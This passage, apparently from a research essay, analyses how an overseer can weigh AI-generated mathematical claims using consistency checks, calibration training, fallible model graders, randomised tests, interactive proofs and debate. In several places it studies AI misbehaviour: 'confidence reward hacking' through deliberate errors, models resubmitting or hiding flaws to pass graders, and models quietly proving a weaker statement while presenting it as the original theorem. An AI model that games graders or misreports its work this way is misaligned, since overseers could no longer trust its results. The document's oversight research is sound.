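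An overseer can run many similar checks on mathematical claims. The credences for a claim and its negation should add up to 1. A claim about all whole numbers should not get a higher credence than the same claim restricted to even numbers.

An overseer can sometimes calculate a minimum penalty without knowing whether a theorem is true. If a model gives the theorem a credence of 0.8 and its negation 0.4, the two squared errors add up to 0.20 if the theorem is true and 1.00 if it is false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would have given 0.18 and 0.98. The overseer can therefore penalize the model 0.02 for error it could have avoided in either case, by the same reasoning as in the accuracy argument for omniscience.

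Passing such checks is much weaker evidence of accuracy than failing them is of error. A failed check proves that at least one credence is wrong, but a model can pass by giving every claim and its negation 0.5 each, or by being confidently and consistently wrong. For example, Fermat could have given "4,294,967,297 is prime" a credence of 0.99, and given both its negation and "4,294,967,297 has a factor between 2 and 65,536" a credence of 0.01. These credences are consistent with each other, but all three are badly wrong because the number is composite.

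In principle, consistency checks are more powerful in mathematics than in forecasting. A false forecast about next year contradicts nothing we know today, whereas a statement that the axioms refute always leads to a contradiction with them. Fermat believed that 2^32 + 1 was prime, and his credences would have become inconsistent as soon as someone asked him to multiply 641 by 6,700,417, because the product is 2^32 + 1. But an overseer would have to find the question that exposes the inconsistency, which can be as hard as finding a disproof. If a model is rewarded only for consistency on the questions an overseer usually asks, it has no incentive to be right about anything else.

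### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models use a much cruder reward, giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that "I don't know" can never be the best response under this rule, because a guess has some chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might give it less credit than a flawed answer. Developers who choose models by their scores on such tests will therefore tend to choose ones that guess instead of answering "I don't know".

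The argument is stronger for some tests than others. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that even a model that knows nothing gains by guessing on a multiple-choice test. With four options, a blind guess earns an average of 0.25 points, while one at an open question earns almost nothing. A bluffed proof earns something only if the grader might accept it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point, and abstaining earns 0. If the target is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, so answering beats abstaining only if p is above 0.75.

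The published version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests whether current models respond to such instructions. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 short factual questions, with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The models abstained more often when the penalty was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

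The experiment also shows how scoring by accuracy alone can discourage a useful fix. In a version where the questions didn't mention a penalty, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 under a rule that deducts one point for each wrong answer.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that stated penalties had even less effect. They tested eleven leading models on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that instructions can't undo training that has always rewarded answering over abstaining.

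One objection to changing the tests is that developers have other reasons to prefer confident models. Xing argues that users want confident answers and that estimating an answer's uncertainty takes extra computation. This may well be true of consumer chatbots, but an overseer deciding whether to build on a theorem has much more to gain from an accurate credence, and the extra computation would cost little compared with a human referee. Kalai and colleagues raise the separate difficulty that people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question. An overseer can easily state one, since it can work out the target from what it stands to gain and lose.

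### Training models to state credences

Developers can also build a scoring rule into training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small language model to give an answer y together with a credence q that the answer is correct. The reward was

(1 if y is correct, otherwise 0) − (outcome − q)²

The first term is necessary because the model chooses the claim as well as the credence. Without it, the model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with a credence of 0. When the term is included, an answer that has a chance p of being correct, given with an honest credence of p, earns an average of p − p(1 − p) = p². This average rises with p, so the model should give the answer it thinks is most likely to be correct.

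With the logarithmic score, however, a model can earn more by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a credence of 0 would earn 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call such deliberate errors "confidence reward hacking" and show that they can arise on ordinary datasets. The Brier version has the same problem if its second term gets too much weight. With double weight, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct earns an average of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, again less than a deliberate error would earn.

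Tan and colleagues also prove that this kind of reward is closely related to Kalai's confidence targets. Multiply the points for each target t by 1 − t, so that a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. A model with credence c answers at every target below c. Adding up its points over all targets from 0 to 1 gives

- if correct: ∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) dt = ½[1 − (1 − c)²]
- if wrong: −∫₀ᶜ t dt = −½c²

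which is exactly half of Damani's reward. Stating a credence is like deciding in advance whether to answer at every possible target.

Damani and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers. They trained models on either mathematics problems or HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The calibration errors were:

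| Training questions | Test questions | Ordinary training | With the Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Other subjects | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Other subjects | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Accuracy on the subject used for training fell by less than one percentage point. The credences also separated correct answers from wrong ones better. In mathematics, the chance that a correct answer had a higher credence than a wrong one rose from 0.47 to 0.67, though a separate model trained only to judge the answers reached 0.78.

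Calibration errors also shrank on unfamiliar subjects, but they were still large. When the model gave different answers to the same question on repeated attempts, its credences in them often added up to more than 1, which fails a consistency check. Calibration also worsens on harder questions within the same subject. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) applied Damani's method to other models and reports that one with 14 billion parameters had a calibration error of 0.04 on a standard set of mathematics problems but 0.23 on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American contest. A smaller model solved none of the AIME problems, yet its average credence in its answers was about 0.39. An overseer should expect calibration to worsen at least as much between contest problems and research.

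Training a model to abstain is a simpler alternative. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on difficult school mathematics with different penalties for wrong answers. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of the total, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems, and correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%. The cautious model is therefore better only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a correct one does good. In a similar experiment on logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 never answered.

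An overseer whose stakes vary would prefer one model that could adjust to any confidence target. Earlier attempts to train one had mostly failed. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace much of the problem to a routine step in the training algorithm, which compares several attempts at each question and divides their rewards by the spread of those rewards. If two attempts are right and two are wrong, a penalty of 1 gives rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and a penalty of 9 gives 1, 1, −9 and −9. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread turns both sets into 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the difference in penalties has no effect on what the model learns.

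He and colleagues removed the division and took steps to stop the largest penalties from dominating. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had clearly learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy was still well short of the 90% target. An overseer should therefore measure the accuracy each target produces on the kind of claim it needs to assess, rather than assume the model meets the target.

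Credences could also help an overseer decide how much computing to buy. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state one credence before it starts reasoning and another afterward, with a Brier-type reward for each. The earlier credence is scored against the fraction of several attempts that succeed, and the later one against the result of the attempt just made. If the earlier credence is very low, the overseer might skip the attempt or try a stronger model.

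All of these experiments used questions with known answers, so a program could mark the responses in bulk. With research proofs, the reward would have to come from a human or model grader who sometimes accepts a bad argument. A proper scoring rule would then teach the model to state the probability that the grader will accept its proof, which may be quite different from the probability that the proof is correct.

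## What a fallible check of a written proof is worth

A model rewarded for passing a grader learns to predict the grader's verdict, whereas the overseer sees the verdict and has to judge how likely the proof is to be correct. Bayes' rule gives that probability from the overseer's prior credence, the share of correct proofs the grader passes, and the share of wrong proofs it passes.

Suppose the overseer starts with a credence of 0.3 that a proof is correct, perhaps because 30% of the model's similar past proofs were correct. The grader passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 such proofs, 300 are correct, and 270 of those pass. Of the 700 wrong proofs, 70 also pass. A pass therefore raises the overseer's credence to 270/340, or about 0.79. A failure lowers it to 30/660, or about 0.05.

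A pass multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the prior were 0.065, the share of Aletheia's responses that correctly answered Erdős's question, a pass would raise the credence only to 0.38.

### Second opinions

Suppose a second grader with the same error rates also passes the proof. If its errors are independent of the first grader's, the odds rise ninefold again and the credence reaches 0.97. If the two graders always give the same verdict, the credence stays at 0.79.

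Most pairs of graders fall in between. If r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both pass a wrong proof is 0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9. For r = 0.4, the chance is 4.6%, compared with 1% for independent graders, and two passes justify a credence of about 0.89.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average of 0.39 among nine language models on a text-labeling task. A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), converts n votes with correlation r into an equivalent number of independent votes, which is 2.18 for these nine models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten models judging which of two answers was better, so their votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

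Even these reduced counts can make a unanimous panel look too reliable. All nine judges in the first study were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. If 5% of wrong proofs contain a mistake that every available grader misses, the overseer's credence can rise from 0.3 to at most 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 0.90, however many graders pass the proof.

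Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, reports how three inexpensive models graded 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems, 341 of which human experts had passed. The strictest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, passed 81% of the correct solutions and 10% of the flawed ones, much like the grader in the example. The other two passed 18% and 28% of the flawed ones. If the models' errors had been independent, all three would have passed about 3 of the 659 flawed solutions. They actually passed 45, and requiring a pass from all three also meant rejecting 76 correct solutions. For an overseer who starts with a credence of 0.3, a pass from DeepSeek alone justifies raising it to 0.78, and a pass from all three justifies only 0.83. Passes from three independent graders with the same error rates would have justified 0.98.

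Not all of the 45 were clear mistakes. The experts had given 32 of them 4 or 5 points out of 7, but the models could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7. The experts' marks can also be wrong. When a stronger model regraded 25 of the 45 without seeing any earlier marks, it agreed with the three models over the experts on ten.

Taking a majority vote can make a pass less trustworthy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studied eight model judges on the answers (not proofs) to a standard set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine calls raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. It raised the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor, 1.052, from 50.7% to 53.4%, so an accepted answer was slightly more likely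 to be wrong. On graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Voting reinforces the verdict most judges already tend to give, so it helps only where most of them can detect the error.

### Resubmitting until something passes

Many proof-writing systems revise a proof until a grader accepts it, and the overseer may see only the final version. Suppose the model has up to ten tries and the grader's verdicts on them are independent. Suppose also that the model either has a sound argument, in which case all its versions are correct, or lacks one, in which case all are wrong. A sound argument is almost certain to pass at some point. An unsound one fails ten times in a row with probability 0.9^10, or 0.35, so it passes with probability 0.65. The overseer's credence after a pass is therefore

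0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65) ≈ 0.40

With fifty tries, 99.5% of unsound arguments would eventually pass, and a pass would leave the credence at 0.30, where it started.

The overseer loses much less if it knows how many tries the model needed. A pass on the first try still justifies a credence of 0.79. A pass on the second justifies only 0.3, because the failure and the pass cancel out exactly, and a pass on the third justifies about 0.05. An overseer should therefore ask for a record of every submission, including the failures.

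The fall to 0.40 depends on the assumption that all ten versions stand or fall together. Iyengar's formula covers the opposite case, in which each try is a fresh attempt with its own 0.3 chance of being correct. Let a be the chance that a try is both correct and accepted (0.27 here) and s the chance that it is accepted at all (0.34). The chance of ending up with a correct proof after at most N tries is

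(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that at least one proof passes. A proof that passes is correct with probability a/s = 0.79, whether N is 1 or 1,000.

Real models are closer to the pessimistic case on hard problems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that programs accepted after many attempts were more often wrong, because models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts and the late acceptances come from the hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of passing attempts that are wrong as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the chance that an attempt is correct, ε the share of wrong attempts that pass, and ρ the share of all attempts that pass. An overseer can therefore compare ρ with ε as a quick test. If a tenth of a model's attempts at a problem pass, and the grader passes a tenth of wrong proofs, the pass rate is what one would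 expect if every attempt were wrong.

A pass supports a claim only to the extent that a wrong claim would have been less likely than a correct one to reach the overseer with a pass. Resubmission makes it easier for wrong claims to get through, and so does showing one proof to ten independent graders and reporting only a favorable verdict. By the same arithmetic, this selective reporting leaves the credence at 0.40.

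### How good the graders are

Grayzel's models could compare each solution with a correct one, but an overseer with a new theorem has no correct proof to compare against. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models check expert-graded olympiad proofs without reference solutions. They scored each model by averaging the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. Scores ran from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each model's two rates were equal, a pass from the weakest model would raise an overseer's credence in a proof from 0.3 to 0.58, and a pass from the strongest would raise it to 0.75.

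The rates differed, and the small models fell behind mainly by accepting flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated a faulty step and endorsed it, or supplied a missing argument without marking the gap as an error. Naik and colleagues found a prompt that makes use of the second habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject the original if it needed any repairs.

They then made twelve calls using eight different prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight calls passed it. With this method, GPT-OSS-120B, another open model, accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones on the largest of their datasets. Making twelve calls with the best single prompt worked less well because the repeated verdicts were highly correlated. Varying the instructions seems to make a model's errors more independent, and it is much easier than finding a different model.

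Research proofs are harder to grade. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, took 16 of the 39 solutions from First Proof's second batch, choosing ones on which the referees agreed. Three were correct, and the other 13 contained 24 distinct errors. In their method, a model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks each module separately.

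In one olympiad solution, a proposition established that a set could not contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma used the proposition as if it meant that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. This error is easy to miss in a long proof but much easier to see when the lemma and the proposition appear side by side.

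On the 16 research proofs, one run of the new method found 66% of the errors, and one plain reading by the same model found 54%. About three-quarters of the complaints from each matched an error the referees had identified. There were only 24 errors, so the gap is about three errors. Extra runs raised the new method's figure to 71%, but extra plain readings hardly helped, so the model seems to have overlooked the same errors in each plain reading.

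These figures understate how often the graders would reject a flawed proof, since they need to find only one of its errors. The study included only three sound proofs, too few to show how often the graders would pass one. On a larger set of 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, a smaller model missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs of either method.

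An overseer should also check which error rate a study measured. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times. An AI judge flagged 29 of the 1,395 proofs as wrong, and two experts who reviewed the flags confirmed 26. The other three flags were on proofs of two propositions about square numbers. The judge had faulted these proofs for omitting the case of cubes, which the standard English edition proves but the propositions don't mention.

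About 90% of the judge's flags were right, but an overseer who receives a pass needs to know how often the judge misses an error. The experts looked for missed errors only in a random sample of 18 of the 371 proofs that took a different route from Euclid's, and found none. If 15% of the 371 had been wrong, a sample of 18 would still have contained no wrong proofs about one time in twenty. The judge was also instructed to treat doubtful cases as valid, which avoids false alarms but makes missed errors more likely.

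### Hume and long proofs

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argued that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes, so a proof makes its conclusion only probable. We can review our reasoning, but the review may be mistaken too, and so may our opinion of the review. Hume thought each further review would add a new doubt, until none of the original confidence remained.

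A review that finds no error should raise the overseer's confidence in a proof, even though its average credence after a review equals its credence before. In the grader example, the overseer starts with a credence of 0.3. It expects a pass with probability 0.34, which would raise its credence to 0.79, and a failure with probability 0.66, which would lower it to 0.05. The average is 0.34 × 0.79 + 0.66 × 0.05, which is 0.3 again. Uncertainty about how often the reviewer passes wrong proofs needn't reduce the confidence that a pass justifies. If the share of wrong proofs that pass might be 5% or 15%, with equal probability, the average is still 10%, and one pass still justifies a credence of 0.79.

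A similar but simpler argument is harder to dismiss. If each step of a proof is correct with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a 200-step proof is free of errors with probability 0.999^200, or about 0.82. At about 700 steps, the probability falls to one half. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, point out that by this reasoning we should trust mathematics less than many everyday beliefs.

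One reply is that errors tend to cluster. Suppose nine proofs in ten contain no errors, and the tenth comes from a careless author who gets 1% of steps wrong. The average error rate is still 0.1% per step, but a 200-step proof is now free of errors with probability 0.91.

Many errors also do little harm. DeDeo and Duede observe that proofs in leading journals often contain gaps and local mistakes but still justify their theorems. If a reader could repair nine out of ten mistakes, the chance that a 200-step proof has no fatal error would be 0.98.

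A proof can also support the same claim with more than one argument. If 200 steps form two separate arguments of 100 steps each, and either is enough to prove the claim, the claim loses its support only if both fail. Each fails with probability 0.095, so both fail with probability 0.009.

Viteri and DeDeo build a model of belief from this third idea. They treat a proof as a network that links each claim to the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it. A simulated reader keeps revisiting the claims, believing or doubting each one according to what the reader currently thinks of the claims linked to it. A claim can therefore gain support from its consequences as well as its premises. For example, a lemma becomes more credible when it leads to a result the reader already had reason to expect. The reader's credence in a claim is the share of the time the reader spends believing it.

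In a single chain of steps, doubt accumulates as Hume's argument predicts. But in a network with enough alternative routes between claims, the reader becomes nearly certain of almost every claim once the error rate per link falls below a threshold. Viteri and DeDeo ran the model on the networks of 48 machine-assisted proofs and four human texts, including Euclid's *Elements* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. At an error rate of 1% per link, the reader's credence in the final theorem exceeded 0.99 for most of the machine-assisted proofs. It was 0.94 for Wiles's proof, whose text leaves out many of the links to shared lemmas.

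The result depends on a balance between the two directions of support. If readers rely too heavily on their sense that a conclusion must be right, their doubts about it lower their confidence in the proof, and even excellent axioms can't offset this. The reader also starts out charitable, with a credence of 0.75 in each claim in the main simulations.

### A proof written to persuade

Both accounts assume an author who is trying to get the proof right. Now suppose the author is only trying to get it accepted, and writes 199 correct steps and puts one false step where readers are least likely to look. The figure of 0.82 no longer applies, because the error did not arise by chance. An overseer who checks 20 of the 200 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the false step.

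Viteri and DeDeo's reader fares worse, because the sound steps raise the reader's confidence in the false one, as does the conclusion if it is plausible. The reader may then become nearly certain of a proof that establishes nothing. Viteri and DeDeo warn that a flawed proof may lead mathematicians to believe a theorem "incorrectly but explosively". Their model describes how people become convinced, and they had no collection of invalid proofs with which to test whether fatal errors leave a recognizable trace in the network.

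A model can write such proofs without intending to deceive if its training rewarded whatever the grader accepted. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that models sometimes changed the problem slightly, by strengthening an assumption or proving only a special case, and presented the result as the original theorem. Every step of such a proof may be valid, so multiplying step probabilities or looking for mutual support would not expose the change. An overseer should have someone compare the proved statement with the original problem as a separate task, because the paper also reports that a single grader asked to check everything tended to miss critical faults.

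Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how graders cope with errors hidden on purpose. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, they planted subtle mistakes in correct solutions to six olympiad problems, producing 48 solutions that experts marked out of 7. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two experts reached 0.76 with each other. The best model reached 0.53 with the experts when it had only the problem and the solution, and no model reached 0.70 even with a correct solution and a marking scheme. But people planted these mistakes to lose a certain number of marks, and a model trained against a particular grader might hide its errors from that grader more effectively.

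Graders also tend to pass a larger share of the wrong answers from stronger models. Iyengar compared programs written by 17 models, using a basic set of tests as the grader and a more thorough set to determine which programs were correct. The basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. If wrong proofs in the main example passed at those rates, a pass would justify a credence of 0.96 for the weak model and 0.55 for the strong one. Iyengar could remove a similar effect in graders that give a numerical score by resetting the pass mark for each model, but pass-or-fail tests have no pass mark to adjust.

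An overseer therefore can't reuse a grader's old error rates for a new model. It has to measure what fraction of the new model's wrong proofs a grader accepts, preferably a grader that played no part in training that model. Some interactive checks avoid this problem because their error bounds hold whatever the prover does.

### When to pay for a check

Suppose that relying on a true claim gains 10 and relying on a false one loses 100. With a credence of 0.79, relying on the claim unchecked is worth 0.79 × 10 − 0.21 × 100, or about −13, so the overseer should not do it. It would need a credence above 100/110, or 0.91. It should pay up to 0.79 × 10, or 7.9, for a perfect check. The same calculation for the other credences in the example gives:

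| Evidence | Credence | Value of relying unchecked | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | −67 | 3.0 |
| A pass within ten tries | 0.40 | −56 | 4.0 |
| One pass | 0.79 | −13 | 7.9 |
| Two passes, correlation 0.4 | 0.89 | −2.4 | 8.9 |
| Two independent passes | 0.97 | 6.9 | 2.8 |

A perfect check is worth most when the overseer's credence is close to 0.91, where relying on the claim and ignoring it seem about equally good.

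A fallible check is worth running only if its verdict could change the decision. After one grader has passed the proof, a second independent grader is worth about 5.1, because a second pass would raise the credence to 0.97 and the overseer would then rely on the claim. If the correlation between the graders is 0.4, the second verdict is worth nothing by itself, because two passes would raise the credence only to 0.89 and the overseer would ignore the claim either way. An overseer who wrongly assumed independence would use the second grader and then rely on the claim, losing 2.4 on average each time both graders passed it.

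A cheap grader can still help the overseer decide which proofs to spend money on checking further. Suppose a perfect check costs 5. At a credence of 0.3, the check is worth only 3, so the overseer should not buy it. If the overseer runs the grader first and buys the perfect check only for proofs that pass, it buys the check for 34% of proofs and gains 7.9 − 5 = 2.9 on each. That is about 1.0 per proof submitted, less the cost of the grader. In Grayzel's study, the cheapest grader cost about a sixth of a cent per proof.

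## Questioning a stronger prover: randomised checks, interactive proofs and debate

An overseer has to estimate a grader's error rates from past proofs, and those estimates may not hold for a new model. Some mathematical claims can instead be tested with a check that has a proven limit on its error rate, and this limit holds no matter who makes the claim. The best-known example is the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers.

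To test an odd number n, write n − 1 as d × 2^s, with d odd. Choose a random number a between 2 and n − 2, and find the remainder when a^d is divided by n. Then square the result s − 1 times, keeping only the remainder each time. If n is prime, the list of remainders either starts with 1 or contains n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly composite, and a is called a "witness" to that.

Fermat believed that n = 4,294,967,297 was prime, but this test shows that it is composite. Here n − 1 is 2^32, so d is 1 and the list starts with the chosen number itself. If the list starts with 2, the sixth entry is n − 1, so n passes. If it starts with 3, the 32nd and last entry is 10,324,303, and n − 1 never appears, so 3 is a witness.

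Michael Rabin proved that if n is composite, at least three-quarters of the possible choices are witnesses. A composite number therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/4, and 20 rounds with probability at most 1/4^20, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. Resubmission, which makes a grader's verdicts much less reliable, has little effect on this test. If a model submitted a thousand composite numbers, the chance that any of them passed would be at most about one in a billion.

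This bound applies to the chance that a composite number passes. An overseer needs the chance that a number that passed is composite, which also depends on the prior. A random 300-digit number has about a 1 in 691 chance of being prime. Since a prime always passes, 20 passes leave a chance of at most 1 in 1.6 billion that the number is composite. If the prior odds had been a billion to one against its being prime, 20 passes could leave a chance of 1 in 1,100, and ten more would reduce that to one in a billion. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran 2009) points out that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds, so even a very skeptical overseer soon has enough evidence. At odds like these, a bug in the program is a much bigger worry than a composite number passing by chance.

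### Is a random test as good as a proof?

Mathematics journals don't accept 20 passes of a randomised primality test as proof that a number n is prime. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, argues that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason for this. Trial division, which tries every divisor up to the square root of n, does count as a proof, but it needs far more calculations and so offers more opportunities for mistakes. Suppose each division has a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong. If n is the product of two different primes, only one division can reveal this, and an error there makes n look prime. The chance of that error is about a thousand times the bound on the chance that n passes all 20 rounds of the randomised test.

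Easwaran grants that reliability can't explain the journals' policy and proposes another reason, which he calls transferability. An expert can become convinced by a deductive proof by considering its steps, without trusting the author. An author who reports a random test can publish the numbers used, and readers can repeat each calculation, but they can't tell whether the numbers were chosen at random. Up to a quarter of the possible choices may fail to show that a number is composite, so a dishonest author could find a hundred that fail and report only those.

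A fixed public list wouldn't solve this, because the author could choose a composite n that passes for every number on the list. For example, 3,215,031,751 passes for 2, 3, 5 and 7, although it equals 151 × 751 × 28,351.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can run the test with their own random numbers. How the author chose the original numbers is a historical fact, which no mathematical paper needs to establish. Readers of ordinary proofs also have to fill gaps themselves, and do so in different ways. Easwaran had considered reruns, and counts them as reproducing evidence, as in science, rather than transferring an argument.

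I think Jackson is right about what an overseer needs, since the overseer can rerun the test. But Easwaran's worry becomes serious when the author is a model. If a model reports that a number passed a hundred rounds, the overseer has only the model's word for it. The overseer can instead run 20 rounds with its own random numbers, and if the number passes, the odds shift by a factor of a trillion.

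### Checking a count without counting

An interactive proof extends this idea to a conversation. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks random questions before deciding whether to accept it. The protocol must be complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

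Azar and Micali's Merlin told Arthur how many assignments make "(x or y) and (x or z)" true, and Arthur paid him without verifying the answer. With a few more messages, Arthur can verify it by the sum-check protocol, which dates from 1990. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "x or y" equals x + y − xy, and the whole formula becomes

f(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(x + z − xz)

Merlin claims that f adds up to 5 over the eight assignments.

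1. Merlin adds up f over the four combinations of y and z, leaving x open, and sends the result, x² + 2x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 4, which add up to 5, as they should. Arthur picks a random number from 1 to a million, say 7. The polynomial equals 64 there, so Merlin now has to show that f(7, y, z) adds up to 64.
2. Merlin leaves y open and sends 56 − 48y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 56 and 8, which add up to 64. Arthur picks 3, where the polynomial equals −88.
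3. Merlin sends 66z − 77. Its values at 0 and 1 are −77 and −11, which add up to −88. Arthur picks 5, where the polynomial equals 253.
4. Arthur works out f(7, 3, 5) himself. It is (−11) × (−23) = 253, so he accepts.

Suppose Merlin claims that the total is 6. The values of his first polynomial must add up to 6, so he can't send the true one. He might send x² + 3x + 1, which equals 71 at x = 7. The true sum there is 64, so he must now defend another false claim, about a sum with one variable fewer. If his claims remain false, Arthur catches him at the last step. Merlin escapes only if Arthur happens to pick a number at which the false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and two different straight lines at no more than one, so Merlin's chance over the three rounds is at most 4 in a million.

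A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 assignments, but Arthur needs only 100 rounds and one calculation with the formula. If the formula combines 300 conditions of the form "x or y or z", and Arthur picks from 10^18 numbers, a false count survives with probability below one in 10^15. (In practice he works with remainders after division by a large prime, to keep the numbers short.)

Arthur can do this because a wrong polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point. A count that is off by one may reflect a mistake about a single assignment, which he would be very unlikely to find by sampling. The protocol turns that mistake into a wrong polynomial, which he will almost certainly detect by checking it at a random number. Adi Shamir extended the method to every question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponential time.

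The 1992 theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs is a related result that lets a verifier check a proof without questioning the prover. Someone who skips a line of an ordinary proof may miss its only mistake, but any formal proof can be rewritten in a longer form in which a false claim produces errors throughout the text. The verifier reads a few randomly chosen positions, and their number doesn't grow with the length of the proof. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof of the permitted length, any text the prover supplies fails at least half the time, so 40 repetitions bring the chance of a pass below one in a trillion. The prover must commit to the whole text before learning which positions the verifier will read.

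These guarantees depend on random choices that the prover can't foresee. If Merlin had known that Arthur would pick 7, he could have claimed a total of 6 and sent 3x² − 13x + 8. Its values at 0 and 1 are 8 and −2, which add up to 6, and its value at 7 is 64. He could then have answered honestly for the rest of the protocol, and Arthur would have accepted the false total.

The claim must also be precise enough to turn into a polynomial or a formal proof, and 177 pages of mathematical prose are not. The verifier has to follow the protocol exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check without error, which a human reader can't do. An honest Merlin would also have to add up 2^100 terms, which no model can do, so an overseer needs protocols in which the prover's work is feasible too.

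### Debate and the flaw that nobody can find

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed replacing the random questions with an opponent. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. Training both systems to win should encourage honesty if lies are harder to defend than the truth.

Suppose Alice claims that a formula with 100 variables has exactly a trillion solutions, and Bob knows she is wrong. Alice must say how many solutions make the first variable true and how many make it false. These counts must add up to a trillion, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. After 100 such rounds, the judge can test the one remaining assignment. If both sides play perfectly, a judge with little time can settle any question in the same large class that Shamir's protocols cover. *Debate is efficient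 with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort by how many bits of the transcript the judge must inspect, and concludes that complex questions require very few.

But perfect play may take an infeasible amount of computation. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the resulting problem of obfuscated arguments, which had also come up in practice. Suppose Alice claims that a 300-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two 150-digit primes that neither she nor Bob knows. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, so he knows that one of these claims is false. But he would have to factor the number to find out which one, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he picked a range at random in every round, he would reach the factor about once in 10^150 debates.

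The judge could run the primality test too, but most claims have no such test. The judge also can't rule against anyone whose argument is too spread out to check, because an honest Alice with a real prime would make the same argument.

### Betting against probabilities

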